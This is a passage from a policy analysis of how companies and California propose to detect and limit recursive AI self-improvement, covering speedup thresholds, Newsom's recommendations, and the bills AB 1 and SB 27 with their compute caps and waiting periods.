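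One weakness of this line is that it depends on the company's own past. Suppose one company used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and another gained 15, and both now gain 22. The first has more than doubled its pace and crosses the line, but the second, which is now just as fast, would need to reach 30. The measurement is also slow and uncertain, and people have disagreed over whether Anthropic's speedup was slightly above or below 2. OpenAI's thresholds instead depend on what a model can do, so they apply to one model at a time and could miss an acceleration from many models working together.

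California's proposals are aimed at the most advanced stage of AI self-improvement. On 18 November the state published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. They include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model can "design its own successor without human input".

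That definition, read literally, would miss most of what matters. A laboratory could automate 99 percent of its research, leave people to do the last 1 percent, and work up to 100 times as fast as before without meeting the definition. A company could deliberately avoid it by having an employee approve each design. The definition would cover a laboratory that had removed people completely, but by then the state would have little time to use its power.

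Other parts of the proposals would apply earlier. The state would require independent testing during training and development as well as at release, so outside testers could examine the unreleased models in which a speedup is likely to appear first. It would also require companies to disclose how much of their AI research they had automated. A power to order an emergency shutdown would help only if somebody recognised the emergency, which might never happen if the acceleration were gradual.

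These are still proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. But his term starts about four months after Newsom's order, and in that time a company working at twice its earlier pace would make eight months' worth of progress.

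*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, one of two bills introduced on 7 December, which would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit of 10²⁶ would have missed them.

The other bill, SB 27, is meant to control the pace of AI progress without waiting for it to reach a particular point. It would limit the share of computing power that a laboratory may use for AI research, make the laboratory wait before using a new model for that research, and let the state set speed limits on progress. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five laboratories advancing fastest, and that the state's emergency services office would adjust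 the caps every three months.

A cap on the share of computing power would need constant tightening. If a laboratory's computing power grew 3.3-fold in a year and its software became three times as efficient, it could run about ten times as much AI research labour under the same cap. To keep that labour constant, officials would have to cut the permitted share by more than 40 percent every quarter. Speed limits would avoid this problem by restricting progress directly, but officials would need to measure progress reliably over a few months. METR found this difficult even with access to Anthropic's internal records.

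The waiting period is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because officials don't have to decide whether self-improvement has begun or how fast it is. Suppose each new model takes three months to build and makes research 1.5 times as fast. Four rounds in a year would make research about five times as fast. A three-month wait after each model would allow only two rounds, which would make research 2.25 times as fast. Testers would also have three months to examine each model before it helped to build the next one. But the rule would not slow a laboratory outside the five, which could use the time to catch up.
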